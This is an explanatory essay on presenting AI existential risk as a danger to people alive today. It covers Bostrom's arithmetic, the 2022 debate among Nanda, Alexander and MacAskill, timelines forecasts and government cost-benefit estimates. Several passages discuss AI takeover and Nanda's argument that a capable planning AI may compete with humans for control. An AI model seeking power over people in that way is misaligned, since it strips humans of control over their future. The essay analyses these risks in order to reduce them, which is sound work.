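# Presenting AI existential risk as a danger to people alive today: the argument, its adoption by safety researchers, and its effect on priorities

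## Why the case for reducing existential risk first rested on future generations

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will kill every human being or leave humanity permanently unable to shape its own future. Many of the researchers who first took up the problem did so for the sake of future generations. They reasoned that the greatest loss in such a catastrophe would be the people who never got to live, who could vastly outnumber everyone now alive. From about 2022 a different argument spread, often among the same researchers: AI may well kill people alive today, and that is reason enough to work on preventing it. Both arguments support much of the same work, but they have different implications for which disasters matter most and how long it would be worth waiting for safer machines.

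### The vocabulary

Longtermism is the view that protecting the interests of future generations should be a key moral priority. It gives a government reason, for example, to bury nuclear waste deep enough to protect people ten thousand years from now. Strong longtermism makes those interests *the* key priority. In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, the philosophers MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) argue for the strong version on the grounds that an astronomical number of people could exist in the future and that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. Thornley's *Summary*, a digest of a longer paper by Greaves and MacAskill, distinguishes two forms of the claim, one about how good an action is and the other about what people ought to do. A strong longtermist with money to give away would usually pass over malaria nets, which save lives this year,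 if the same money could make human extinction even slightly less likely.

Extinction is the death of every human, for example from an engineered virus. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is one kind, and another would be a world in which everyone survives but AI systems permanently hold all the power. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of a disaster that kills or harms a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. A nuclear war that killed two billion people would be such a disaster even if civilisation recovered three centuries later.

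The arguments divide between two moral views. Someone with a person-affecting view counts the interests of existing people and gives no weight to bringing new people into existence. Someone with an impersonal view also counts the value of lives that may or may not come to exist. An imaginary virus that leaves everyone healthy but sterile shows the difference. Someone with a person-affecting view would regret only the grief of couples who wanted children and the hardship of a last generation growing old with no one to look after it. Someone with an impersonal view would consider those harms small compared with the loss of all the human life that the virus had prevented. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar judgement when he claimed that the step from 99 percent of people dead to 100 percent is worse than the step from none to 99 percent.

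### Bostrom's arithmetic

The classic statement of the argument from future numbers is *Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003). Bostrom began by estimating how many people the reachable universe could hold. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars. Computers built around a single star could perform perhaps 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. On those figures the supercluster could sustain some 10^38 simulated human lives, and Bostrom concluded that each century of delay in settling it loses about that many potential lives. For readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person, Bostrom also gave an estimate based on ten billion biological humans around each star, which puts the loss at more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

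Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though this argument seems to favor speed. His reason was that developing technology late loses far less than never developing it. He describes an existential risk as one in which a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He calculated that reducing such risks by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

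To reconstruct the figure, suppose that the settled region would last a billion years and produce equal value in each of them. A delay of ten million years would then lose 1 percent of the total, and raising the chance of settling the region by one percentage point would add 1 percent. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the same increase would make up for an even longer delay, whereas people could realistically cause or prevent delays of only decades. Bostrom therefore gave utilitarians the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

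The maxim holds, at least roughly, on any view that adds up value across people and does not discount the future steeply, so it does not require strict utilitarianism. It does require that people alive now can change the odds in a direction they can foresee. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) addresses this requirement in a long section on "cluelessness", the worry that nobody can tell what an action will do in the very long run. But if people can change the odds at all, the expected benefit is huge, because even a tiny probability multiplied by 10^38 lives is a colossal number. This feature of the argument has attracted people and put them off in about equal measure.

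Bostrom used "astronomical waste" in his title to mean a future that comes late, but later writers mostly use it to mean a future that fails or goes badly. The effective altruism reference entry *Astronomical waste* recommends "astronomical stakes" for the newer sense.

### What the 2003 paper told people who count only the living

Bostrom also asked what a person-affecting utilitarian should conclude. The paper's definition nominally covers people who will come to exist as well as those who already do, but a footnote excludes nearly all future people. Any action large enough to affect the far future also changes which sperm fertilises which egg. Different people are then born, so no particular future person is worse off than they would otherwise have been.

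If only people alive now count, and none of them will live long enough to benefit from the resources of space, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of six billion people, the world's population at the time. Bostrom put that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, existential risk would be a very important concern but not a completely dominating one, and where to give one's effort would depend on "detailed calculations" about where it would do most good. Much of the later debate consists of those calculations.

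The answer changes if some people alive today might survive to share in an advanced civilisation, for instance through a cure for ageing. Bostrom thought it unwarranted to put the chance below about 1 percent, given the poor record of technological forecasts. An existing person could then gain billions of subjective years of life, and would lose them either through extinction or by dying of old age before the cure arrived. A person-affecting utilitarian must therefore weigh speed against safety, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) presents a formal model of this trade-off. Bostrom had raised it more than two decades earlier, in a paper that people usually cite for the conclusion that safety should come first.

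### How the argument became a route into AI safety

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, led people to choose careers based on this argument. The movement took shape in Oxford around 2009 to 2011, at first with a strong interest in global poverty. Its members compared causes by asking how much good an additional dollar or working hour would do. Anyone who applies that test and accepts Bostrom's figures will conclude that reducing existential risk does more good than nearly anything else, and many EAs who reached that conclusion decided that AI was the largest such risk. A student might join because of an interest in malaria charities, encounter the argument about future people in a reading group, and then get advice on how to become an AI safety researcher. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd had founded an organisation, 80,000 Hours, to give such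 career advice.

So much of the early field came to AI through a moral premise about people who do not yet exist. The technical problem did not require starting there, and some people started instead from the belief that AI was likely to kill everyone. Starting with the moral premise made recruitment harder, because listeners who objected to counting merely possible people had little reason to consider the argument about AI.

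### The argument from present lives

The present-generation argument leaves that premise out. Its proponents word it in various ways, but the steps are these:

1. AI capable of causing a global catastrophe may well arrive while many people now living are still alive.
2. If it arrives, the probability that it causes such a catastrophe is not trivial.
3. The catastrophe would probably kill most or all of the people then living.
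4. Work done now can reduce that probability by a worthwhile amount.

Therefore reducing AI risk deserves priority for the sake of people now living, whatever one thinks of future generations.

A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Few problems are that large, so the argument from present lives does not need to count 10^38 future lives. TIME (2024) reported that a majority of the AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave at least a 5 percent chance of "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes". That wording supports the probability better than it supports the number of deaths, because a researcher could have been thinking of a world in which people lose control but survive. The argument therefore also depends on whether a hostile or indifferent AI would actually kill everyone, which is disputed.

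If only present lives count, human effort also has to reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile. A strong longtermist can justify the work with almost any reduction, but someone who counts only people alive today has to ask what the same money would buy elsewhere. Reducing the risk by one in a trillion would save less than a hundredth of a life in expectation, and a few malaria nets would do more good.

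### Why the date matters only against a lifespan

Longtermists would consider extinction in 2040 only slightly worse than extinction in 2140, because nearly all of the future would be lost either way. On a person-affecting view, the extra century is decisive, because practically everyone alive today will have died of other causes by 2140.

Between those dates, the loss shrinks gradually. Bostrom estimates that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, based on a global life expectancy of roughly 73 and a median age just over 30. Someone who is 33 in 2026 and would otherwise live to 73 would lose 35 years to a catastrophe in 2031 and 16 years to one in 2050. That person would lose nothing to one in 2070, although today's small children would still be only middle-aged. Moving the expected date from 2050 to 2031 therefore more than doubles the years this person stands to lose.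 An earlier date raises the probability of disaster only if it leaves less time to prepare.

### Timelines in late 2026

Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, and much of the apparent disagreement about them comes from people stating different levels. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several events that a timeline may refer to, including the development of a system with certain capabilities, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, visible takeover by AI, and the physical death of every person. Nearly all published figures are for capabilities. The present-generation argument depends on when the deaths would occur, which would be later, and nobody has measured how much later.

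The most careful broad survey gives the latest dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's answers, from April and May of that year, to questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting, gave the same 80 percent chance and a median date of 2047.

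News reports tend to leave out the condition. An expert who holds both median views gives only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, and would put the chance at 50 percent some years after that. The same panel expected AI to reach a narrower milestone much sooner, succeeding 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast for that milestone was 2030 among the experts and 2028 among the superforecasters.

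These dates are probably too late. Every group on the panel gave a median forecast of three to four hours for the longest such task that AI would manage by the end of 2026. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had already recorded three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts less so. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one such problem, on the equations of fluid flow. However, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet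 have large effects on GDP or employment, and a definition that covers every desk job may be more like those measures than like a mathematics test.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the early end of the range of forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that all of them expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than employ a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given the superhuman researcher even odds of arriving before 2029. The biggest influence on them was a METR report estimating that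 progress at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They gave a lot of weight to one report about one company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Mowshowitz has updated in the same direction and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. The same post cites a prediction from Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

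These forecasts are more than twenty years apart. That gap matters a great deal for deciding what to do next year, but less for the argument from present lives. The 33-year-old in the earlier example would be 57 in 2050, with 16 years still to lose. Even on the slower median forecasts, then, AI of the relevant kind has a substantial chance of arriving within the lifetimes of most people now living.

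### What the word "existential" leaves behind

Some effective altruists object that nobody can argue for reducing existential risk as such without longtermism, because the concept already contains it. Bostrom's definition includes annihilation, which anyone can count in present deaths, but it also includes the permanent and drastic loss of potential, meaning what humanity might have become over a very long time. Value lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future and can no longer be changed, is a loss of this kind, as is a permanent loss of advanced technology. Greaves and MacAskill likewise treat extinction as only one way of affecting the far future and separately discuss lasting states that humanity survives.

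The word "existential" adds to the confusion because it sounds like "extinction", and many people use the two as synonyms. They also confuse when a catastrophe would happen with when its losses would occur. An AI takeover next year would be a near-term event, but nearly all of the loss that makes it existential would be in the far future.

The objection is correct as a point about definitions, but how much it matters in practice depends on how AI would go wrong. Extinction has received most of the field's attention and money, and if an AI takeover would kill everyone, the argument from present lives covers the main danger without relying on longtermism. If a takeover would leave people alive and fed but powerless, a longtermist could still regard it as one of the worst events in history. Someone who counts only existing people would have to judge it by how badly those people fared and for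 how many of their remaining years.

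## The 2022 proposals to argue from existential risk without longtermism

At the start of 2022, introductory courses in effective altruism often taught the moral philosophy before AI risk, and some students got stuck on the philosophy. Three posts that year proposed leaving it out.

### Nanda's two thresholds

Neel Nanda made the proposal in February 2022 in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*. He had just joined Anthropic, and he later led the Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside AI models. Nanda claimed that most of what effective altruism recommends can be supported by believing either that AI has at least a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction within one's lifetime, or that disease, most plausibly from an engineered pathogen, has at least a 0.1 percent chance of doing so. With eight billion people alive, those thresholds come to 80 million and 8 million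 expected deaths.

Nanda offered himself as an example. He worked full-time on AI safety, though he was "highly skeptical" of total utilitarianism and vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views. He gave people now alive somewhat more weight than people of the near future, and significantly more than people of the distant future. He did not really identify as a longtermist, and he thought these disagreements with his colleagues had basically no important implications for what he did.

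Nanda supported the 1 percent figure by arguing that engineers can probably improve on human intelligence, because evolution produced it under severe constraints, such as the energy a brain uses and the width of the birth canal. He also argued that a less intelligent species may survive only because a more intelligent one allows it to, as is now true of gorillas and humans. An AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands what power would let it do may have a reason to compete with people for control. Nanda thought this argument was plausible enough to justify 1 percent, though not obviously right. His own estimate was 10 to 20 percent, with high uncertainty.

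Nanda also admitted that extinction is a very high bar, since a disaster would have to kill even Australian farmers and the crews of nuclear submarines. The case is much stronger for a disaster that kills nearly everyone or brings down civilisation for a time. A longtermist has to care a great deal about the difference between such a disaster and extinction, but Nanda wrote that he cared about it less, because preventing the collapse of civilisation seemed to him a worthy enough life goal. His values therefore support work on a wider class of disasters than the existential risks in his title.

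The thresholds measure the size of a problem, not how much one more researcher or dollar would reduce it. Nanda allowed that someone could accept his arguments and still justifiably think global poverty, factory farming or climate change is an even bigger problem. The two beliefs therefore make AI a serious candidate for a person's career without showing that it is the best choice. Showing that would require a comparison of costs, which the forecaster Eli Lifland later attempted, using malaria nets as the benchmark.

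Nanda's main concern was persuasion. Every extra claim in an argument gives the listener another reason to reject it, and he thought the claims about AI were strange enough already. Some readers replied that longtermism was the wrong part to cut, because the basic case for it takes two or three sentences, while his minimal case for AI risk ran to more than a page.

### Alexander's version and the date behind it

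In April Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the same case in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He had read Nanda's post, and apologised in the comments for forgetting how much of it he was repeating. His version was blunter, warning readers under about 50 that unaligned AI (AI that does not pursue what people want) "might kill you and everyone you know". Alexander thought that philosophers whose real motive was longtermism should say so. With everyone else he preferred to start from the danger of dying, because listeners would then question the claim that most needed checking, that there is a high chance of everyone dying soon, instead of raising objections about the year 30,000.

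The age of 50 makes sense given the forecast he was using. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, had estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined it as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution, and more exactly as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports that she gave a 10 percent chance of this by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. A reader aged 50 in 2022 would be 80 in 2052, her median date.

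Alexander also claimed that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely disagree about what to do. He accepted a few exceptions, such as raising economic growth by a hundredth of a percent a year, which would compound over centuries, but saw few longtermists working on them. To show what a real disagreement would look like, he imagined a choice between saving a billion people from poverty with certainty and preventing a nuclear war that has a 1 percent chance of killing all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. A short-termist is then indifferent, while a longtermist chooses to prevent the war because of all the people who would otherwise never be born.

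If the chance of war is half a percent instead of 1 percent, the short-termist should choose to relieve poverty. The longtermist should still prefer to prevent the war until its probability falls to about two in a billion, so the two disagree at every probability between that and 1 percent. The lower threshold assumes 50 quadrillion future people. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2022), MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* arrives at this number by assuming that humanity keeps its present size for another 500 million years.

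Alexander's defence was that nobody faces such a choice. No charity can lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty, and he had included that only to make the numbers work out. In a more realistic comparison, he valued a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse at about 7,000 lives, which the best global health charities could save for $30 million. He doubted that longtermists were asking for $30 million for so small a chance, partly because that much money could probably buy a far better one and partly because nobody can reliably calculate probabilities that small.

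Those two reasons are in tension. At Alexander's price, a short-termist should fund AI safety only if it costs less than $300 billion to lower the risk by one percentage point. He may well be right that it costs less, but there is no way to confirm that the two sides agree about a grant if nobody can calculate its effect.

Because the war in his example kills everyone, it also obscures a disagreement between short-termists and longtermists. If the war left 1 percent of people alive, the short-termist's total would fall only from 100 million lives to 99 million. For a longtermist, those survivors might be the difference between losing the whole future and losing very little of it. Commenters gave shelters and plans for rebuilding after a disaster as examples of work the two sides would disagree about.

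### A 41 percent chance, given an early death

In July a safety researcher living in Britain, a man of 23, worked out what the argument meant for his own life and posted the result on the Effective Altruism Forum under a pseudonym. He wanted to know how likely AI was to kill him within 30 years, compared with everything else that might. The calculation has three inputs:

1. The chance that AI of the relevant kind arrives by 2052. He used Cotra's year-by-year figures, and his result implies about 47 percent.
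2. The chance of an existential catastrophe if it does arrive. He took 7.9 percent from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.
3. The chance that a British man of 23 dies of other causes within 30 years. Actuarial tables gave 5.3 percent.

Multiplying the first two gives 0.47 × 0.079, or a 3.7 percent chance of dying because of AI. Adding the 5.3 percent chance of dying young from ordinary causes gives a total of roughly 9 percent, and AI accounts for 41 percent of that. No single ordinary cause made up more than a quarter of the 5.3 percent, so on these figures AI was the most likely cause of an early death for him.

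The next table varies the date and the risk but keeps the 5.3 percent fixed. Each cell gives the chance that AI kills a 23-year-old man within 30 years, and then AI's share of his total chance of dying in that time.

| Risk of catastrophe if the AI arrives | 20% chance it arrives within 30 years | 47% chance | Certain to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% (share 4%) | 0.5% (share 8%) | 1% (share 16%) |
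| 7.9% | 1.6% (share 23%) | 3.7% (share 41%) | 7.9% (share 60%) |
| 25% | 5% (share 49%) | 11.8% (share 69%) | 25% (share 83%) |

The estimated risk affects the result more than the date of AGI does, because people disagree about the risk by a larger factor. The author thought 7.9 percent was too low and Cotra's dates were too late. He guessed a 25 percent risk and even odds of AGI by 2040, which would put AI well above all ordinary causes of death combined.

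The slower forecasts lead to much the same answer for a man who is 23 in 2026. British mortality has hardly changed. The Office for National Statistics' *National life tables* put male life expectancy at birth at 79.1 years for 2022 to 2024, against 78.7 for 2019 to 2021. Interpolating between the published dates from the expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in 2026 implies a chance of a little under half that AGI arrives by 2056, so the middle column applies again. The right-hand column applies for anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's dates.

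The post's headline claim is less well supported than its arithmetic. Carlsmith's 7.9 percent is not a probability of death, because it includes outcomes in which people permanently lose control of the future but stay alive. However, Carlsmith more than doubled his overall estimate after publishing the report, which strengthens the case for the headline. The post also left out other catastrophes. One commenter assumed a 0.39 percent chance each year of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, and a 50 percent chance that a given Briton would die in it. That gives a risk of nearly 6 percent over 30 years, higher than the figure for AI. Others in the movement have put the nuclear risk much lower, but the author accepted the point and added a warning that the post was no reason to put AI ahead of other global catastrophic risks.

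Another reader objected to counting only early deaths. People who die young usually die of the things that kill young people, so this count will always make bus accidents look important next to Alzheimer's disease, which is not in itself a reason to worry more about buses. For a man of 53, perhaps half of whose contemporaries will be dead in 30 years anyway, the same 3.7 percent would be a small share of the total risk of death. The author replied that an early death takes away more years of life. That is true, and it suggests a better measure, the expected years of life lost. Being killed by AI in his forties would take 35 or 40 years from the author, so a 3.7 percent chance of it shortens his expected life by about a year and a half. That is a serious loss from a single cause for a healthy young man, and the figure does not depend on assuming that he dies young.

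He did not claim that self-interest justified a career in AI safety, since one person's work barely changes that person's own risk. He also did not think he had shown that AI was the top priority on a person-affecting view, because that would also depend on costs and the problem's tractability. He expected AI to be the top priority if the future counted for even two to ten times as much as the present, a far smaller weight than 10^30.

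### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill answered Alexander in a long comment a few weeks before *What We Owe the Future* was published. He said he now preferred to promote longtermism rather than strong longtermism. He was more confident of the weaker claim and thought that in practice it recommended the same actions most of the time. He doubted that anyone could tell by reasoning alone which message would spread. He also pointed out that "existential risk" in practice mostly means AI risk, which many people disliked because they saw it as a tech industry hobby or a doomsday cult.

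His deeper objection was that people should promote their goals and not the means to them. If circumstances change or new information appears, only people who share the goal will switch to better means. One of his examples was the advice to eat less meat for one's health. People persuaded this way by a campaigner who wants to spare animals may replace beef with chicken, which makes more animals suffer because a chicken provides far less meat than a cow. His other example was the 1970s campaign against nuclear power, which left environmentalists hostile to what he considered one of the best clean technologies. He granted that short-termists and longtermists might agree for the moment about what to do, though he doubted it, and he thought new evidence or more money could end any such agreement.

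MacAskill then gave three ways the new pitch could fail. The first involves value lock-in. Developers might succeed in making AI do what its controllers want, and the controllers might then use it to lock in poor values permanently. MacAskill thought a large part of the future's expected value could be lost this way. Someone who joined to avoid being killed has no particular reason to work on this problem, unless those values would also make life miserable for people now alive.

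The second possibility is that the pitch creates opponents. If people who are not longtermists are told that AI will transform their lives, some will notice that the change could be good and might even give them a kind of digital immortality. If they also think the risk of misalignment is small by comparison, they will want AI sooner. MacAskill called this a common view in Silicon Valley. These people would understand the argument correctly, since they would be facing the trade-off between speed and safety that Bostrom had raised in 2003.

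MacAskill's third case was a marked slowdown in AI progress over the following ten years. The danger would then seem too distant to threaten the people who had joined to save their own lives, and they would move on to other things instead of the next most useful longtermist project. Those who had warned of the danger would get a bad reputation.

So far the opposite has happened. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that Cotra's date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and puts the current range of opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Her forecast relied on the growth of effective compute, which is the computing power available for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Her model and its successor had effective compute growing by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Most of the error came from algorithmic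 efficiency, which improved by about 200 percent a year, not the assumed 30 percent. With the corrected figures, the successor model gives 2030. These shorter timelines have made the present-generation argument stronger since 2022.

A slowdown could still come. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) thought in July that fully automated AI research was plausible by 2028, but also saw a very real chance of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s. By 2030 the industry will be using a huge fraction of the world's computer chip output and will no longer be able to expand by taking chips from phones and games. A slowdown at that point would test MacAskill's third case.

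MacAskill proposed promoting both longtermism and the idea of existential risk, and seeing how each caught on. He leaned towards longtermism because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed.

### Nanda's answer, and the need for a high probability

Nanda replied that most of this seemed reasonable but did not affect his main point, which was that teaching longtermism first adds an unnecessary step to getting people to work on AI risk. They have to accept the arguments about AI either way, and he argued that accepting longtermism beforehand does not make this much easier. Once they accept those arguments, longtermism no longer affects their decision. He knew of very few people who believed that AI might well kill everyone but chose to work on a different problem because they did not care about future people.

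Nanda also worried that people who heard the problem described as a debate about 10^30 future lives might decide it was not for them, even if they would have agreed about the technical danger. Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, made a similar point to the movement's recruiters in 2023. Nanda doubted that spreading better values through society would matter much if transformative AI was less than 20 years away, because cultural change is slow. He conceded that his reasoning applied to recruiting for careers and not to broad shifts in social values. He also conceded that longtermism might still lead people to work on AI risk, if those who came for the philosophy stayed among effective altruists long enough to hear about AI.

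Nanda was right that persuading someone of two controversial claims is harder than persuading them of one, as long as the shared claim is equally hard to argue in both cases. It may not be, because a longtermist needs to believe much less about AI, as another commenter on Alexander's post observed. If the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 30 years were only one in a thousand, it could still be the most important problem to a longtermist. To a short-termist it would mean 8 million expected deaths, and at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, deaths 30 years away count for less than a quarter as much as deaths today. The argument that AI threatens you and everyone you know needs a probability of at least about 1 percent, and preferably tens of percent.

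Alexander's own prices show how much the argument depends on the size of the risk. In early 2022 Open Philanthropy had about $20 billion. If it had spent everything on AI safety, it would have needed to lower the risk by about 0.07 percentage points to do as much good as the best health charities, counting only present lives. That is less than a hundredth of a 10 percent risk, a modest reduction for $20 billion, but two-thirds of a 0.1 percent risk.

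The same commenter thought the arguments for a high probability were brittle, consisting either of long chains of philosophical claims or of stand-in measurements like Cotra's. The commenter believed experienced researchers relied instead on a feeling they had built up over years and could not pass on in a few paragraphs. The error in Cotra's forecast partly supports this criticism, since a few poor estimates, one above all, moved her date by about twenty years. But that error concerned when AI would arrive, and correcting it helped the argument from present lives. There were no comparable measurements of the chance that AI would then kill people. Someone else who often talked to newcomers reported that newcomers accepted the basic ideas of longtermism more readily than the idea that AI might kill them personally, and suggested being open about both the philosophy and the forecast.

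## Shulman and Thornley's case from government cost-benefit analysis

Alexander compared AI safety with charities that can save a life for a few thousand dollars. But rich governments will spend millions to prevent the death of one of their own citizens, so for them a much smaller reduction in risk can justify the same spending. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue on this basis that governments should do far more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. Shulman had made the case in a 2021 interview, when he was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Thornley is the philosopher who wrote the digest of Greaves and MacAskill's paper.

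### How a government values a prevented death

The value of a statistical life is the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate it from what people pay to avoid small risks. Suppose the average person would pay $1,180 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand people would together pay $11.8 million, and on average this would save one of their lives. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. American agencies mostly infer their figures from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

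A cost-benefit test of a safety measure then has five steps:

1. Estimate how much the measure lowers each person's chance of dying.
2. Multiply by the number of people, which gives the expected number of deaths prevented.
3. Multiply by the value of a statistical life.
4. Discount benefits that arrive later. At 7 percent a year, a benefit ten years away counts for about half.
5. Compare the result with the cost.

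Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours ran a short version of this test in a newsletter in autumn 2021. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 3.3 million of about 330 million Americans in expectation. Todd valued the reduction at $16.5 trillion, which implies $5 million a life. If it cost less than $165 billion, the benefits would be more than 100 times the cost. Shulman used $4 million a life in his interview. The total rises in proportion to the value per life:

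| Value per life | Origin of the figure | Value to the US of one percentage point less extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | Shulman's interview | $13.2 trillion |
| $5 million | Implied by Todd's newsletter | $16.5 trillion |
| $7 million | Department of Transportation, low | $23.1 trillion |
| $11.8 million | Department of Transportation, main | $38.9 trillion |
| $16.5 million | Department of Transportation, high | $54.5 trillion |

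These totals apply the method to much larger risks than those it is based on. At $11.8 million a life, lowering the risk by a full percentage point is worth $118,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person. Wage studies show how much extra pay people accept for risks about a hundred times smaller, and few households could pay a hundred times as much for a proportionally larger reduction. The method is more reliable for small reductions. At Todd's price per life, lowering the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth $16.5 billion, or $50 a person.

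### Shulman's common-sense case

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the main reason to prioritize preventing these disasters is factual, not philosophical. He said the chance of a disaster that kills billions of people alive today is alarmingly high, and governments could reduce it at a reasonable cost. Valued at $4 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth about $1,300 trillion. For the risk of extinction over the next century, he used the one-in-six estimate from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Cutting that risk by a hundredth, or a sixth of a percentage point, would then be worth $2.2 trillion to the United States. Shulman expected the first reductions to cost far less, with benefits probably exceeding costs by more than 1,000 to 1.

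If Shulman was right, governments were failing by a standard they already applied to roads and air pollution. He attributed this to voters seldom thinking about rare disasters. Governments spend more on flood defences in the years just after a big flood, then cut spending as memories fade, although the yearly chance of a flood has not changed. COVID-19 caused over 15 million excess deaths and cost well over $10 trillion, and he expected the failures behind the response to it to be worse for threats nobody has yet experienced, such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI. He cited asteroids as an example of success. The same kind of calculation helped NASA get money to search for objects on a collision course with Earth, and prominent figures such as the judge Richard Posner and the economist Larry Summers promoted it.

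Shulman and Thornley also point to an incentive problem. Anyone who works for a safer world bears much of the burden and gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Politicians have little to gain either, since few voters know about the risks.

The $2.2 trillion figure has two weaknesses as an argument from present lives. The forum comment *X-risk as a focus for neartermism* quoted it with the word "present" inserted before "American lives", and a reply noted the first weakness, which is that Ord's one in six is the chance of existential catastrophe, not of extinction. The second is that Ord's estimate covers a century. If the disaster came in 2090, most of the Americans it killed would not have been born by 2021.

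### The programme Shulman and Thornley costed

The later chapter deals with the problem of the century-long timeframe by looking only at the next ten years. It also counts deaths directly, defining a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if the risk is constant. Since a global catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

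The AI figure is still Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe, so it may overstate the deaths. But spreading the AI risk evenly over the century probably assigns too little of it to this decade, because timelines have shortened so much.

Shulman and Thornley then put together a ten-year programme for the US government and set its cost at under $400 billion. Their itemised total is $319.6 billion:

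| Part of the programme | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment, laboratory safety and other biodefence | $176.4 billion |
| A network that tests waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |

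Only about 3 percent of the money would go to AI. This would fund research on making powerful systems do what people intend, on understanding what happens inside them, and on rules and institutions for their development.

Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole programme would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They also assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end. Discounting at 7 percent a year, the highest rate in federal guidance, reduces the benefit to $646 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, still more than the programme costs.

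Shulman and Thornley's best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points, which makes the benefits more than 5 times the cost. Also using the main value of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate raises the ratio to over 20. These figures exclude the benefits of preventing smaller disasters and saving lives abroad. Other countries would also gain, and might share the cost. A $1 trillion measure that achieved a 0.1-point reduction would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious assumptions, but could be worthwhile for a group of countries.

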